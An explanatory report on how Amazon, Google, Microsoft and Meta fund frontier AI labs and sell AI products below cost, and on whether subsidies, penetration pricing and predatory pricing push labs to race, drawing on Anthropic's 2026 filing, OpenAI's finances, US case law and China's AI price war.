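# How cloud provider subsidies and below-cost AI products affect the race in frontier AI

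## Who pays for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are standalone companies, while Google and Meta run labs inside much larger businesses. The work is so expensive that a handful of technology firms, chiefly Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, pay for much of it. They buy shares in outside labs, supply labs with computing capacity, run their own labs, and offer some AI products for less than they cost to provide.

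Only some of this money is subsidy, though critics and journalists often use the word for all of it. The rest is ordinary investment or trade, and the difference matters when judging whether the money makes labs hurry.

### Why labs need so much compute

Compute means the chips and data-center capacity that labs use to train and run models. A model starts as a very large set of numbers with arbitrary values. In training, the lab has the model predict pieces of text, measures how far off each prediction was, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Later rounds reward the model for solving problems or producing code that works. Bigger models with more training have generally been more capable, so each generation tends to need more chips than the last, and labs use still more capacity on experiments that never become products. Labs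 spend all of this money before release, and the amount doesn't depend on how many people use the model.

Inference means running a trained model to answer users. One answer takes little chip time, but the bill grows with the number of users and the length of the task. An AI agent that writes software for hours uses far more chip time than a chatbot that answers a grammar question.

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's costs for computing capacity and related equipment were roughly double its revenue, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), which analyzes the document the company filed in October 2026 before listing on the stock market. A year later, these costs had fallen to 55 percent of revenue, but revenue for the half-year had grown to $16.3 billion, so the costs came to about $9 billion. OpenAI forecasts spending roughly $750 billion on compute through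 2030, according to the industry newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, though Zinner warns against adding up the contracts in the filing, since some set a minimum payment and others let either side cancel.

AI companies can build data centers instead of renting them, as Anthropic has started to do with a $50 billion project in Texas and New York. But Parekh estimates that one gigawatt of AI data center capacity, which uses enough electricity to power a city the size of San Francisco, costs more than $50 billion and takes a couple of years or longer to build. A site of that size would cost about three times what Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026.

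Cloud providers, the firms that rent out computing capacity, already have such sites and can run them more cheaply. Microsoft attributes this to scale in its annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026), because large data centers cost less per unit of capacity and pooling many customers with different patterns of demand keeps the machines busier. Cloud providers can also afford the investment. Amazon expects $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, largely on AI data centers, and reported a free cash flow deficit of $42.4 billion over twelve months, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Few firms could keep building with a deficit that large. Microsoft reported net income of $36.6 billion for the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, in its *FY27 Q1* results, and its capital spending that quarter was $45.2 billion, according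 to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). In June 2026, Microsoft had also signed leases worth $329.1 billion, mainly for data centers, that had not yet begun.

A lab that wants to grow quickly rents computing capacity, and the firms with the most to rent out also build models. Google sells Gemini to many of the companies Anthropic wants as customers, and Amazon sells its own Nova models. Anthropic also rents capacity from another rival, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In its final prospectus, the document that sets out a share offering for investors, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as firms that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Sales of Claude through cloud providers' marketplaces brought in about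 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the providers keep a fee on those sales.

### Four channels of money

The oldest and simplest way to fund AI is for a company to pay for its own lab, as Google does for Gemini and Meta does for its models. This funding is also the hardest to measure from outside, because spending within one company produces no contract or share price. Capital spending is the usual proxy, but it is a rough one. Amazon's $220 billion in capital spending covers robots and satellites as well as data centers, and most of the data centers serve paying customers rather than Amazon's own researchers.

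A firm can also fund an outside lab by buying a minority stake in it, which economists call partial ownership. Siegler (2026) estimates in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* that Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI before the lab's funding round of early 2026. When Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent of it and Google 13.4 percent, both in non-voting shares. These stakes have grown fast. In January 2024, the FTC, the US competition regulator, began a study of the three main partnerships of the time, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It counted a little over $20 billion of investment across all three. By the day of the listing, Amazon and Google had put some $51 billion into Anthropic alone.

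Cloud providers can also support labs by giving them compute on special terms, such as discounts, free credits, or priority access when chips are scarce. FTC staff found that the partnerships included large amounts of discounted computing. In one internal document, a cloud provider's employee complained that a few large customers with "steep discounts" were hoarding scarce chips. The FTC redacted the size of the discounts, so the public doesn't know how much this support is worth. Only the capacity that a lab gets on better terms than other buyers counts as support, however large its cloud contract is. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI brought Microsoft more revenue in the September 2026 quarter than the Xbox business did, but this is money the lab pays to the cloud provider.

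The last channel is products sold below cost. Users get a free chatbot or a cheap subscription, and the lab or its parent company absorbs the loss. *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, from the market research firm Forrester, calls AI usage "still partially subsidized", though whether a given product loses money depends heavily on which costs one counts.

### When is it a subsidy?

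A subsidy here means either support from a firm on better terms than an unconnected investor or seller would offer, or a product priced below its incremental cost. Incremental cost is what the firm would save by not supplying the product.

Suppose a cloud provider pays $100 million for a tenth of a lab, and in the same week a pension fund with no other dealings with the lab buys the same kind of shares at the same price. The cloud provider has not subsidized the lab, because an unrelated investor was willing to pay the same price. But if the pension fund would have paid only $70 million for that tenth, the other $30 million from the cloud provider is a subsidy.

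Suppose the lab spends $90 million on training a model, sells $50 million of subscriptions, and spends $35 million on inference to serve the subscribers. It loses $75 million on the year. Without the subscriptions it would have lost $90 million, so they leave it $15 million better off. Their price is therefore above incremental cost and contains no subsidy, even though journalists might well report that the lab sells its product at a loss. If inference had cost $60 million, the subsidy would be $10 million. This reasoning assumes that the lab would have trained the model anyway. If it trained the model only to serve these subscribers, the incremental cost would include the $90 million for training, and subscription revenue would fall $75 million short of covering it.

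The same logic applies to real cases, but they are harder to assess. As part of Anthropic's listing, Google bought about $10 billion of shares at $83 each, the same price the public paid, so the price alone shows no subsidy. But Google also sells Anthropic a lot of compute, and two firms that trade with each other can hide a subsidy in either deal. A generous share price could make up for expensive chips, or the reverse. Finding the subsidy would require valuing all the deals together, and outsiders rarely see enough of the terms to do that. Amazon's early loans to Anthropic carry no interest, but Amazon is compensated because they convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

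Reported losses can also mislead. Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes it to the rising value of the company's own shares, which increased the paper cost of notes that investors could convert into those shares. Cash flow over the same months was positive, at $3.9 billion, and the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The cloud providers' money was therefore not mainly covering a shortfall in Anthropic's daily business in 2026, although outside money clearly was in early 2025, when compute alone cost twice what the company earned.

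### The main ties in late 2026

| Tie | Main channels | Headline figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Shares, compute | $10 billion of revenue to Microsoft from OpenAI in one quarter | Quarter to September 30, 2026 | Microsoft's quarterly filing, in Bishop |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Shares | $50 billion pledged by Amazon: $15 billion up front, the rest on conditions | March 2026 | Siegler |
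| Amazon and Anthropic | Shares, compute | About $18 billion invested by Amazon | November 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| Google and Anthropic | Shares, compute | About $33 billion invested by Google | November 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Shares, compute | At least $44.9 billion of cloud spending promised by Anthropic through May 2033 | October 2026 | Anthropic's filing, in Zinner |
| Google and its own lab | Own budget | More than $51 billion of property and equipment bought by Google's parent, Alphabet, for all its businesses in one quarter | Quarter to September 30, 2026 | D'Innocenzio |
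| Meta and its own lab | Own budget | No separate figure for the lab | – | – |

These figures can't be added together, because some are payments already made, some are promises, and in two rows the money goes from the lab to the cloud provider. The table is more useful for showing how the firms are connected. Microsoft and Amazon each have a stake in both of the leading independent labs, while Google owns part of one and competes directly with it. Both labs buy compute from firms that would gain if customers switched to a rival model.

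### Races and safety work

Competition becomes a race when each developer gains by being first or ahead, and so may trade caution for speed. Most industries aren't like this. Two bakeries on one street compete on price and quality, but neither gains much by opening a week before the other. Frontier AI has several features of a race. Customers build their software around the model that is best when they choose, and investors back whichever lab seems to be ahead. A lab whose models help with its own research may also find that a small lead grows. Anthropic's filing, as Mowshowitz reads it, comes close to describing a race. He takes it to say that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and that it will slow development only if the whole industry does.

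A developer might give up safety work for speed. This work includes the testing, safeguards, security and research that reduce the harm a model could do. It requires salaries for researchers, scarce chips that could otherwise train the next model, and weeks of testing before release, during which a rival may release first. A rich backer can help with salaries and chips. It is much less clear that funding makes a developer more willing to delay a release, especially if the backer wants a return by a certain date or the rival has a rich backer too.

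More funding could make a lab more cautious or speed it up. It might pay for a larger safety team and spare the lab from rushing out a product to cover its bills, or it might pay for a bigger training run and an earlier launch, and push competitors to do the same. The terms of the funding probably matter as much as the amount, and they reflect what the funder hopes to gain. The remaining questions are why firms fund AI in these ways and how the funding affects the speed and caution of the labs that receive it.

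## Selling AI products below cost

A firm that deliberately sells a product at a loss expects to earn the money back. With a loss leader, it does so through other products the same customers buy. With penetration pricing, it does so later on the same product, from customers who stay once the price rises or the cost of serving them falls. Both strategies can be profitable even if every rival survives, whereas predatory pricing is profitable only if it drives out or disciplines competitors. Firms also lose money on products by accident, and at least one of the best-known losses in AI began as a forecasting mistake.

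### Loss leaders

Supermarkets are the standard example of selling below cost. In *Retail Pricing and Advertising Strategies* (1994), Rajiv Lal and Carmen Matutes model two stores whose customers know only the advertised prices. Once a customer arrives, the store can charge as much as she is willing to pay for unadvertised products, because going to the other store would take more time. Customers expect this, so they stay home unless a store advertises a bargain. Each store therefore advertises a low price on one product, sometimes below cost, and recovers the loss on the other products customers buy.

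Zhijun Chen and Patrick Rey explain in *Loss Leading as an Exploitative Practice* (2012) why a large store might sell a product below cost even when customers know every price. Suppose a superstore is the only seller of a certain toy, at $30. It also sells cheese for $10 and pays $8 for it. A specialist shop sells the same cheese for $4. The superstore cuts its cheese to $5 and raises the toy to $35. Customers who buy both there still pay $40. Customers who don't mind a second stop keep buying cheese from the specialist, but they pay $5 more for the toy. Selling cheese at a loss therefore lets the superstore earn more from people who don't buy its cheese, even if the specialist stays open.

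Loss leading therefore needs a second product with a good margin, and customers who find it inconvenient to shop around for that product. A cheap, flat-fee coding subscription is usually a weak loss leader because AI labs publish their prices and customers can easily buy usage from a different lab. A programmer who gets used to the tool may persuade her employer to buy large amounts of usage at full price. But the employer has a strong reason to choose the same lab only if it offers something that rivals lack, such as a clearly better model, and such leads tend to be short. Firms that also sell cloud services or office software have more ways to recover a loss.

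### Penetration pricing

Penetration pricing depends on switching costs, which are what a customer loses by changing supplier, such as time spent learning a new system or moving data. In *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), Paul Klemperer models two firms that sell over two periods. In the second period, each firm can charge its existing customers more, because a rival has to undercut it by more than the switching cost to win them. Both firms know this in the first period, so they compete harder for new customers, and the early price can fall below cost. Customers who expect the later price increase respond less to the low early price, which limits how far the firms cut it.

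Suppose a lab loses $40 a month on each subscriber for 12 months, or $480 each. It then raises the price and earns $30 a month for 24 months, or $720, from each subscriber who stays. If half stay, the lab earns $360 per original subscriber, which is $120 less than it lost. If 90 percent stay, it earns $648 and comes out $168 ahead. The lab breaks even if two-thirds stay.

Subscribers usually leave gradually, so the plan has less margin for error than it appears to. If 3 percent of the remaining subscribers leave each month after the price rise, the lab earns about $519 per original subscriber, enough to make the plan profitable. At 4 percent, it earns about $468, which is too little.

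The lab also needs enough money to survive the first year and a profit margin in later years that competition doesn't remove. In AI, that margin may come from cheaper inference rather than higher prices, which is easier on customers. But rivals' inference costs fall too, and they can pass the savings on to customers.

### When a flat fee loses money

A plan can lose money even though most of its subscribers are profitable. Suppose a lab charges $200 a month for a plan. Nine in ten users cost the lab $80 a month to serve, while one in ten runs coding agents all day and costs $1,500. The lab makes $120 on each ordinary user and loses $1,300 on each heavy one. The average cost is 0.9 × $80 + 0.1 × $1,500 = $222, so the lab loses an average of $22 per subscriber each month.

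Small changes in the share of heavy users determine whether the plan makes or loses money. It would break even if heavy users were about 8.5 percent of subscribers instead of 10 percent, or if the lab capped each heavy user at $1,280 of service. At 15 percent, the loss would grow to $93 per subscriber. A flat fee tends to raise the share of heavy users, because it most appeals to people who plan to use the product most.

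Stories about heavy users often report their usage at list prices, meaning what they would have paid under metered billing. This can exaggerate the loss. If the $80 and $1,500 were list prices and the lab's costs were half those amounts, the plan would cost the lab $111 per subscriber and earn it $89.

### From flat fees to metering and advertising

In early 2023, Microsoft was losing more than $20 a month on the average user of GitHub Copilot, its $10-a-month assistant for programmers, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that October. Some users cost it as much as $80 a month. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was losing money on ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan, because people used it much more than expected. He had chosen the price himself and thought it would make money. The Copilot losses fit penetration pricing, since Microsoft could expect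 inference to get cheaper. The ChatGPT Pro losses look more like the flat-fee problem.

Coding products moved away from unlimited use soon afterwards. In June 2025, GitHub began charging for requests to the strongest models beyond a monthly allowance, and the coding tool Cursor replaced a fixed number of requests with an allowance based on the cost of usage. That August, Anthropic added weekly limits aimed at the heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming agent. In the first half of 2026, about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue came from business customers who paid by usage, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Charging by usage protects the lab from the cost of heavy use, but it moves the risk of a large bill to the customer. Forrester reports that some organizations have already pulled back from Claude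 Code because of its running costs.

Most casual chatbot users won't accept being charged by usage, so OpenAI instead began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Advertising revenue has since risen from a yearly rate of $2 billion to $3 billion, about 6 percent of the company's total, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese business report on OpenAI's growth. If ChatGPT had a billion free users, that would be $3 a year from each, which would cover the cost of serving them only if the average free user cost less than 25 cents a month. Free users whose advertisements cover their cost aren't subsidized. The others are worth serving at a loss only if enough of them later pay. In early December 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users.

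Some free offers are penetration pricing. From November 2025, OpenAI gave people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, a low-priced plan, so the first of them had to decide in November 2026 whether to start paying. Free open models, which anyone can download, are different because whoever runs one pays for the chips, so an extra user costs the developer almost nothing. The developer may never recover what it spent on training, but it isn't pricing below incremental cost. Amazon released its first free open model, Ergo, in early December 2026.

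### Do labs sell AI at a loss?

Whether Anthropic sells its products below cost depends on which costs are counted. If only inference is counted, its sales in the first half of 2026 were very profitable. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn, which left about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* presents this margin as an answer to doubters. The margin was much lower a year earlier. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers had grown by 135 percent, so it must have been about $1 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.2 billion.

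These totals also limit how much Anthropic can have lost on subscriptions. Its revenue from everything except metered business usage was about $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, more than it spent on serving all its customers. If that revenue came from subscriptions, then subscriptions as a whole earned more than they cost to serve, though some heavy users may have cost far more than they paid. This conclusion would be weaker if Anthropic records some of its inference costs under another heading, as a company might do with answers to free users.

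Outsiders can't check which individual products sell below cost. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that the company doesn't publish how many tokens it processes or what each one costs. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which labs bill most usage. Anthropic's average is also a poor guide to other sellers. According to PitchBook's research note for investors, *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), the lowest token prices on the market are below the cost of serving those tokens.

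The average cost of inference can also differ from the cost of serving one more customer, which determines whether a price is below incremental cost. An extra customer costs a lab almost nothing if it has rented chips sitting idle, but if chips are short, the lab has to pay for more at short notice. Anthropic was short of chips in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A price that easily covered the average cost of inference that quarter could have been below the cost of serving the last few customers.

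Labs also have to pay to develop their next model. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. Its revenue covered this and inference, leaving about $4.2 billion for sales, administration and everything else. This may not be the right comparison, because the revenue came from models that Anthropic had trained earlier and more cheaply. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on a model that earns $2 billion after inference costs the following year, when the lab also spends $4 billion on a successor. The first model makes a profit of $1 billion, but the lab loses $2 billion in the second year. Growth alone can produce such losses, and they are harmless if the successor also pays for itself.

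Skeptics doubt that successor models will keep paying for themselves. In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that a frontier model loses most of its value within months, when a newer one appears, so the lab has little time to recover its cost. They also doubted that labs could ever serve users profitably, even before training costs. Anthropic's accounts, published two months later, show that one company can. But a lab that has to replace its main product every few months can't treat research as an optional expense, so the accounts don't settle whether it can recover its training costs.

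Compute is the largest cost for an AI company as a whole. Anthropic's compute costs were about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of its revenue a year later. Zinner explains that the ratio fell because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity Anthropic had committed to in advance, so the fall doesn't show that each answer became cheaper to produce. The research firm Sacra also warns against reading the ratio as a profit margin on sales, because it includes compute that isn't used to serve customers.

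| Anthropic | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | About twice revenue | About 200% | $2.1 billion loss |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | $1.7 billion loss |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | $974 million profit |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | $567 million loss |

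Anthropic returned to a loss in the third quarter partly because of expensive short-term compute and partly because of a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.3 billion over the first nine months of 2026 and earned $2.4 billion in interest on its cash and investments. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over the same period, according to Sacra. The official net loss was $104 billion, but nearly all of that was an accounting effect of the company's rising share value. Anthropic was close to breaking even by the measures that reflect its daily business, while also paying for the next generation of models.

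OpenAI as a whole is losing money. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20 percent below its target, according to press reports collected in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The company expected to use up $45 billion of cash over the year, which Huxiu says is 80 percent more than it had forecast at the start of 2026. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts its operating loss in the latest quarter at $13.5 billion but gives no source. Huxiu's comparison with Anthropic implies that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion. If Landymore's figure covers the same quarter, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue.

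A loss of that size could come from cheap subscriptions, free users, research, or all of these. OpenAI is privately held and doesn't publish accounts that separate them, so outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT's paid plans still sell for less than they cost to run. The company can afford to keep losing money for a while, since it holds $130 billion, according to a person familiar with its finances who spoke to Forlini.

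### How easily customers switch

Penetration pricing fails if customers leave as soon as the low prices end, and some AI customers can leave easily. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many labs' models through one connection, switching models takes little more than changing a name in the code. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on November 17, took 5.9 percent of spending there, compared with 23.9 percent for GPT-6 at the same point after its September release. A lab that had used low prices to attract those users would have lost most of its investment within weeks. But people choose OpenRouter partly because it makes switching easy, so they are probably less loyal than the average customer.

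OpenAI's total revenue held up better, staying flat through October and November. Press reports partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, though growth had stopped weeks before that model came out. Anthropic's growth also slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz links to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's, but its revenue still rose by 47 percent in three months. To the extent that weaker models explain these slowdowns, they reduced new spending more than existing spending. Customers may be slow to leave because they have built software around a model or taught their staff to use it. They may also not have got around to switching yet, and two months is a short time to judge.

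An earlier investors' note, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), argues that business customers become locked in. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, while switching costs last much longer for businesses that have connected a model to their own systems. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares a group of customers' spending with what the same group spent a year earlier, was about 900 percent in September 2026. This mostly measures growth in spending rather than loyalty, since the figure would still be 900 percent if half the customers left and the other half spent eighteen times as much.

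Contracts suggest that customer loyalty is weak. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and that the company has been offering discounts to those who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend. In effect, it is paying customers to accept a contract that makes switching costly, because the technology doesn't. In June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months.

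Prices are not following the pattern of penetration pricing either, since that strategy requires a firm to charge its existing customers more later. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to lower prices on new models and contractual discounts, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is a small part of $17 billion, but a firm recovering its early losses through penetration pricing would be raising prices. If labs do earn back their early losses, they will probably do it through cheaper inference and heavier use.

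Low switching costs therefore weaken the case for penetration pricing but don't eliminate it. The effect is strongest for programmers who buy usage through a shared interface. Chatbot users have less reason to compare models every month, and a chatbot that remembers their earlier conversations gives them some reason to stay. Coding agents may make it easier for business customers to switch, since an agent can rewrite their software to work with a different model.

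### What this does to release timing

A lab that has attracted many users with low prices has more to lose when a rival releases a better model. In the earlier example, each subscriber who stays after the price rise is worth $720 over two years. Suppose a lab has a million subscribers when it raises its price, a rival releases a better model, and the lab's own competing model needs three more months of testing. If that delay lowers the share who stay from 90 to 80 percent, the lab loses $72 million. A lab that had charged a break-even price from the start and attracted only 400,000 subscribers would lose about $29 million from the same delay.

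The $480 that the lab has already lost on each subscriber should not affect its decision about whether to release early, because releasing early won't recover the money. Low prices increase the pressure to release by attracting more users. They may also add pressure from investors, who accepted the losses because they expected most users to stay and will notice if users leave.

Switching costs have the opposite effect. If they keep all but 2 percent of subscribers from leaving during the three months, the delay costs the lab with a million subscribers $14 million instead of $72 million. Switching costs make penetration pricing profitable, but they also make it cheaper to wait once customers have settled on a supplier. Labs have the most reason to hurry before then, while many customers are choosing a supplier for the first time.

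The releases of autumn 2026 fit this account only loosely. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 about two months after GPT-6, and Altman acknowledged that day that the company still had a lot to do to make its models easier to work with. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came out at about the same time and has been gaining market share, Forlini reports. OpenAI may have released GPT-6.2 so soon because it feared losing users, but faster research could equally explain the short gap. No public evidence links the timing of the release to losses on subscriptions.

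The weak reception of GPT-6.2 shows that releasing quickly isn't enough to keep spending growing. Users notice within days when a model is awkward to work with, but few can tell how thoroughly a lab tested it for dangerous behavior. The fear of losing users therefore gives a lab much less reason to spend time on that testing than on making the model easy to use. Large companies that review a supplier's security before signing a contract are a partial exception.

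## Price wars and deep pockets

Low prices can also push a rival out of the market. In *Predatory Pricing*, Bolton, Brodley and Riordan define a predatory price as one that maximizes profit only because it excludes a rival or otherwise weakens competition.

Suppose a cloud provider spends $1 to produce a batch of tokens, sells it for 60 cents, and loses $200 million in a year. If the cheap tokens attract customers who bring in $250 million of profit on storage and databases, the price is a loss leader. If those customers bring in only $50 million, the provider needs some other gain to justify the loss. The price is predatory if that gain comes from bankrupting an independent lab and then raising the price to $1.50.

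The argument that a rich firm can do this to a poorer one has four premises:

1. The rich firm's price is below its incremental cost.
2. The rival can't finance its own losses for as long as the price war lasts.
3. The rival therefore closes, sells itself, or stops competing for the same customers.
4. The rich firm can then charge enough, for long enough, to earn back more than it lost.

### Why the rival's funding matters

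In a 1958 study of Standard Oil, the economist John McGee argued that a large firm would be foolish to start a price war, because it sells more than its rivals and so loses more. If unit costs are equal, a firm with 75 percent of the market loses about three times as much as all its rivals together, as Wansley and Weinstein (2023) recount in *Venture Predation*. The rivals can also shut down for a while and return when prices rise, and buying them out would be cheaper than fighting them.

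In 1966, Lester Telser considered a firm with a "long purse". As Zusai (2012) explains in *Excess Liquidity against Predation*, Telser expected a rational incumbent to buy its rival rather than fight, and to use the threat of a price war to lower the purchase price. A rival with large reserves could ignore the threat and hold out for more, so reserves affect the purchase price even if the price war never happens.

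But a rival without reserves might borrow the money to survive a price war. Stigler (1967), in *Imperfections in the Capital Market*, imagines a small oil company that expects to lose $10,000 in a three-month price war with Rockefeller. If the company is sound, a lender should be willing to advance the money, since the company will earn it back afterwards. Once Rockefeller learns of the loan, he probably won't start the war.

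*A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) explains why a sound company might not get that loan. Investors can't easily tell how well managers are running a young firm, so they protect themselves by threatening to stop funding it if results are poor. The threat gives managers a reason to perform, but it also gives rivals a reason to hurt the firm's results so that it loses its funding.

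A simplified version of the argument shows when this pays. Suppose investors renew a start-up's funding with probability *g* after a good year and *b* after a bad one. A price war raises the chance of a bad year from *p* to *q*, and costs the incumbent *C*. If the start-up's exit is worth *V* to the incumbent, the price war is profitable when

(*q* − *p*) × (*g* − *b*) × *V* > *C*.

Suppose *V* is $1 billion and a price war costs the incumbent $300 million and raises the start-up's chance of a bad year from 30 to 80 percent. If investors always renew after a good year and never after a bad one, the price war is worth $500 million to the incumbent, so it is profitable. If investors renew half the time even after a bad year, it is worth only $250 million, so the incumbent would lose money. But this leniency also gives the start-up's managers less reason to avoid a bad year that would be their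 own fault. The best contract balances deterring predation against disciplining managers, so it may leave some room for predation.

Investors could promise to forgive losses from a price war. Bolton and colleagues think this would rarely work, because outsiders can't reliably distinguish predation from bad management, and proving the difference in court is expensive. They give the example of a cable television company that entered Sacramento, California, with $6 million of outside money and built a network running past 5,000 homes. The incumbent cut its prices drastically. The newcomer stopped connecting customers after eight months and abandoned nearly $5 million of investment, though it later won a $12 million settlement.

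Besides a gap in wealth, this theory requires that the poorer firm's funding depend on its early results, and that the richer firm know this and have a safer source of money.

### Predators with borrowed pockets

Wansley and Weinstein argue that start-ups can also engage in predatory pricing. Venture capitalists give a start-up enough cash to sell below cost, the start-up takes most of the market from its rivals, and the investors sell their shares to people who expect monopoly profits. The early investors can gain even if those profits never arrive.

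Their main example is Uber, which raised around $24 billion from private investors and spent much of it on cheap fares and higher pay for drivers. It lost at least $3 billion in each of the three years before it listed on the stock market, and first reported an operating profit in 2023. By then Benchmark, an early investor, had made about $5.8 billion.

An independent AI lab could follow the same plan. Anthropic fits it poorly, since its revenue in the first half of 2026 was far above the cost of serving customers. OpenAI's large losses fit it better, but they could equally come from research. Both labs also compete with Google, which a start-up's price cuts are unlikely to drive out of business.

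### The US legal test

US courts judge predatory pricing claims by a two-part test from the Supreme Court's decision in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). The plaintiff must prove that the price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's cost and that the seller was likely to recoup its losses through higher prices later. The Court reasoned that without recoupment, below-cost pricing generally benefits consumers, even if it hurts competitors.

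In the case, Liggett, which sold cheap generic cigarettes, accused Brown & Williamson of selling below cost to force Liggett to raise its prices. A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, but the trial court overturned the verdict, and the appeals court and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. Brown & Williamson had only 11 to 12 percent of the market, so most of the benefit of higher prices would have gone to its competitors. To recover each $1 it lost, it would have needed to raise the whole industry's profits by about $9.

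The Supreme Court called predatory pricing "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful". Bolton and colleagues dispute this, citing a review that found predatory pricing in 27 of 40 litigated cases. But courts have made the recoupment requirement very hard to meet, and meeting it would be especially hard in AI, where new competitors keep appearing.

### China's price war

China is the best place to test the theory, because its rich technology firms have repeatedly cut AI prices while competing with much smaller labs. However, KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* traces the start of the price war to a release by a small lab, DeepSeek, which was owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. On May 6, 2024, DeepSeek released its V2 model at 1 yuan, or about 14 US cents, per million input tokens.

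ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, responded on May 15 with a price of 0.8 yuan per million tokens. On May 21, Alibaba cut prices by up to 97 percent, according to TechNode's *Price war in China's AI field expanded* (2024). The price of its Qwen-Long model fell from 20 yuan per million tokens to 0.5 yuan, CDO Magazine reported. Four hours later, Baidu made two of its smaller models free, and Tencent made its smallest model free the next day.

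In early 2026, the fight spread to consumer chatbots. Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance spent billions of yuan on gifts to users over the holiday (a billion yuan is about $140 million). The gifts drew hundreds of millions of people to the firms' apps. The campaign was probably much smaller than the food delivery war of 2025, in which Alibaba alone announced 50 billion yuan of subsidies.

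On February 13, 2026, during the giveaways, China's market regulator summoned seven internet platforms, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance's Douyin, and told them to avoid cutthroat competition, as Cheng (2026) reported in *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition*. New compliance rules also addressed below-cost pricing, according to Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026).

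This was a warning about promotions in general, not a ruling on AI prices. The formal investigation that regulators opened in January concerned food delivery, according to Caixin's *Beijing Tightens Scrutiny of Food Delivery Giants Amid Price Wars* (2026). China also recently banned platforms from using their rules to force below-cost pricing, according to Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China*. That ban targets pressure on merchants and doesn't obviously cover a firm that cuts the price of its own model.

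The warning didn't stop AI price cuts. After some increases early in the year, prices fell again from May. DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 percent, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), and Xiaomi cut some of its prices by up to 99 percent. In June, Tencent's cloud service cut its prices for running DeepSeek's V4 models by up to 97.5 percent. Analysts described a rush for market share but also pointed to falling costs and narrowing gaps between models, Jiang (2026) reported in *AI for less*.

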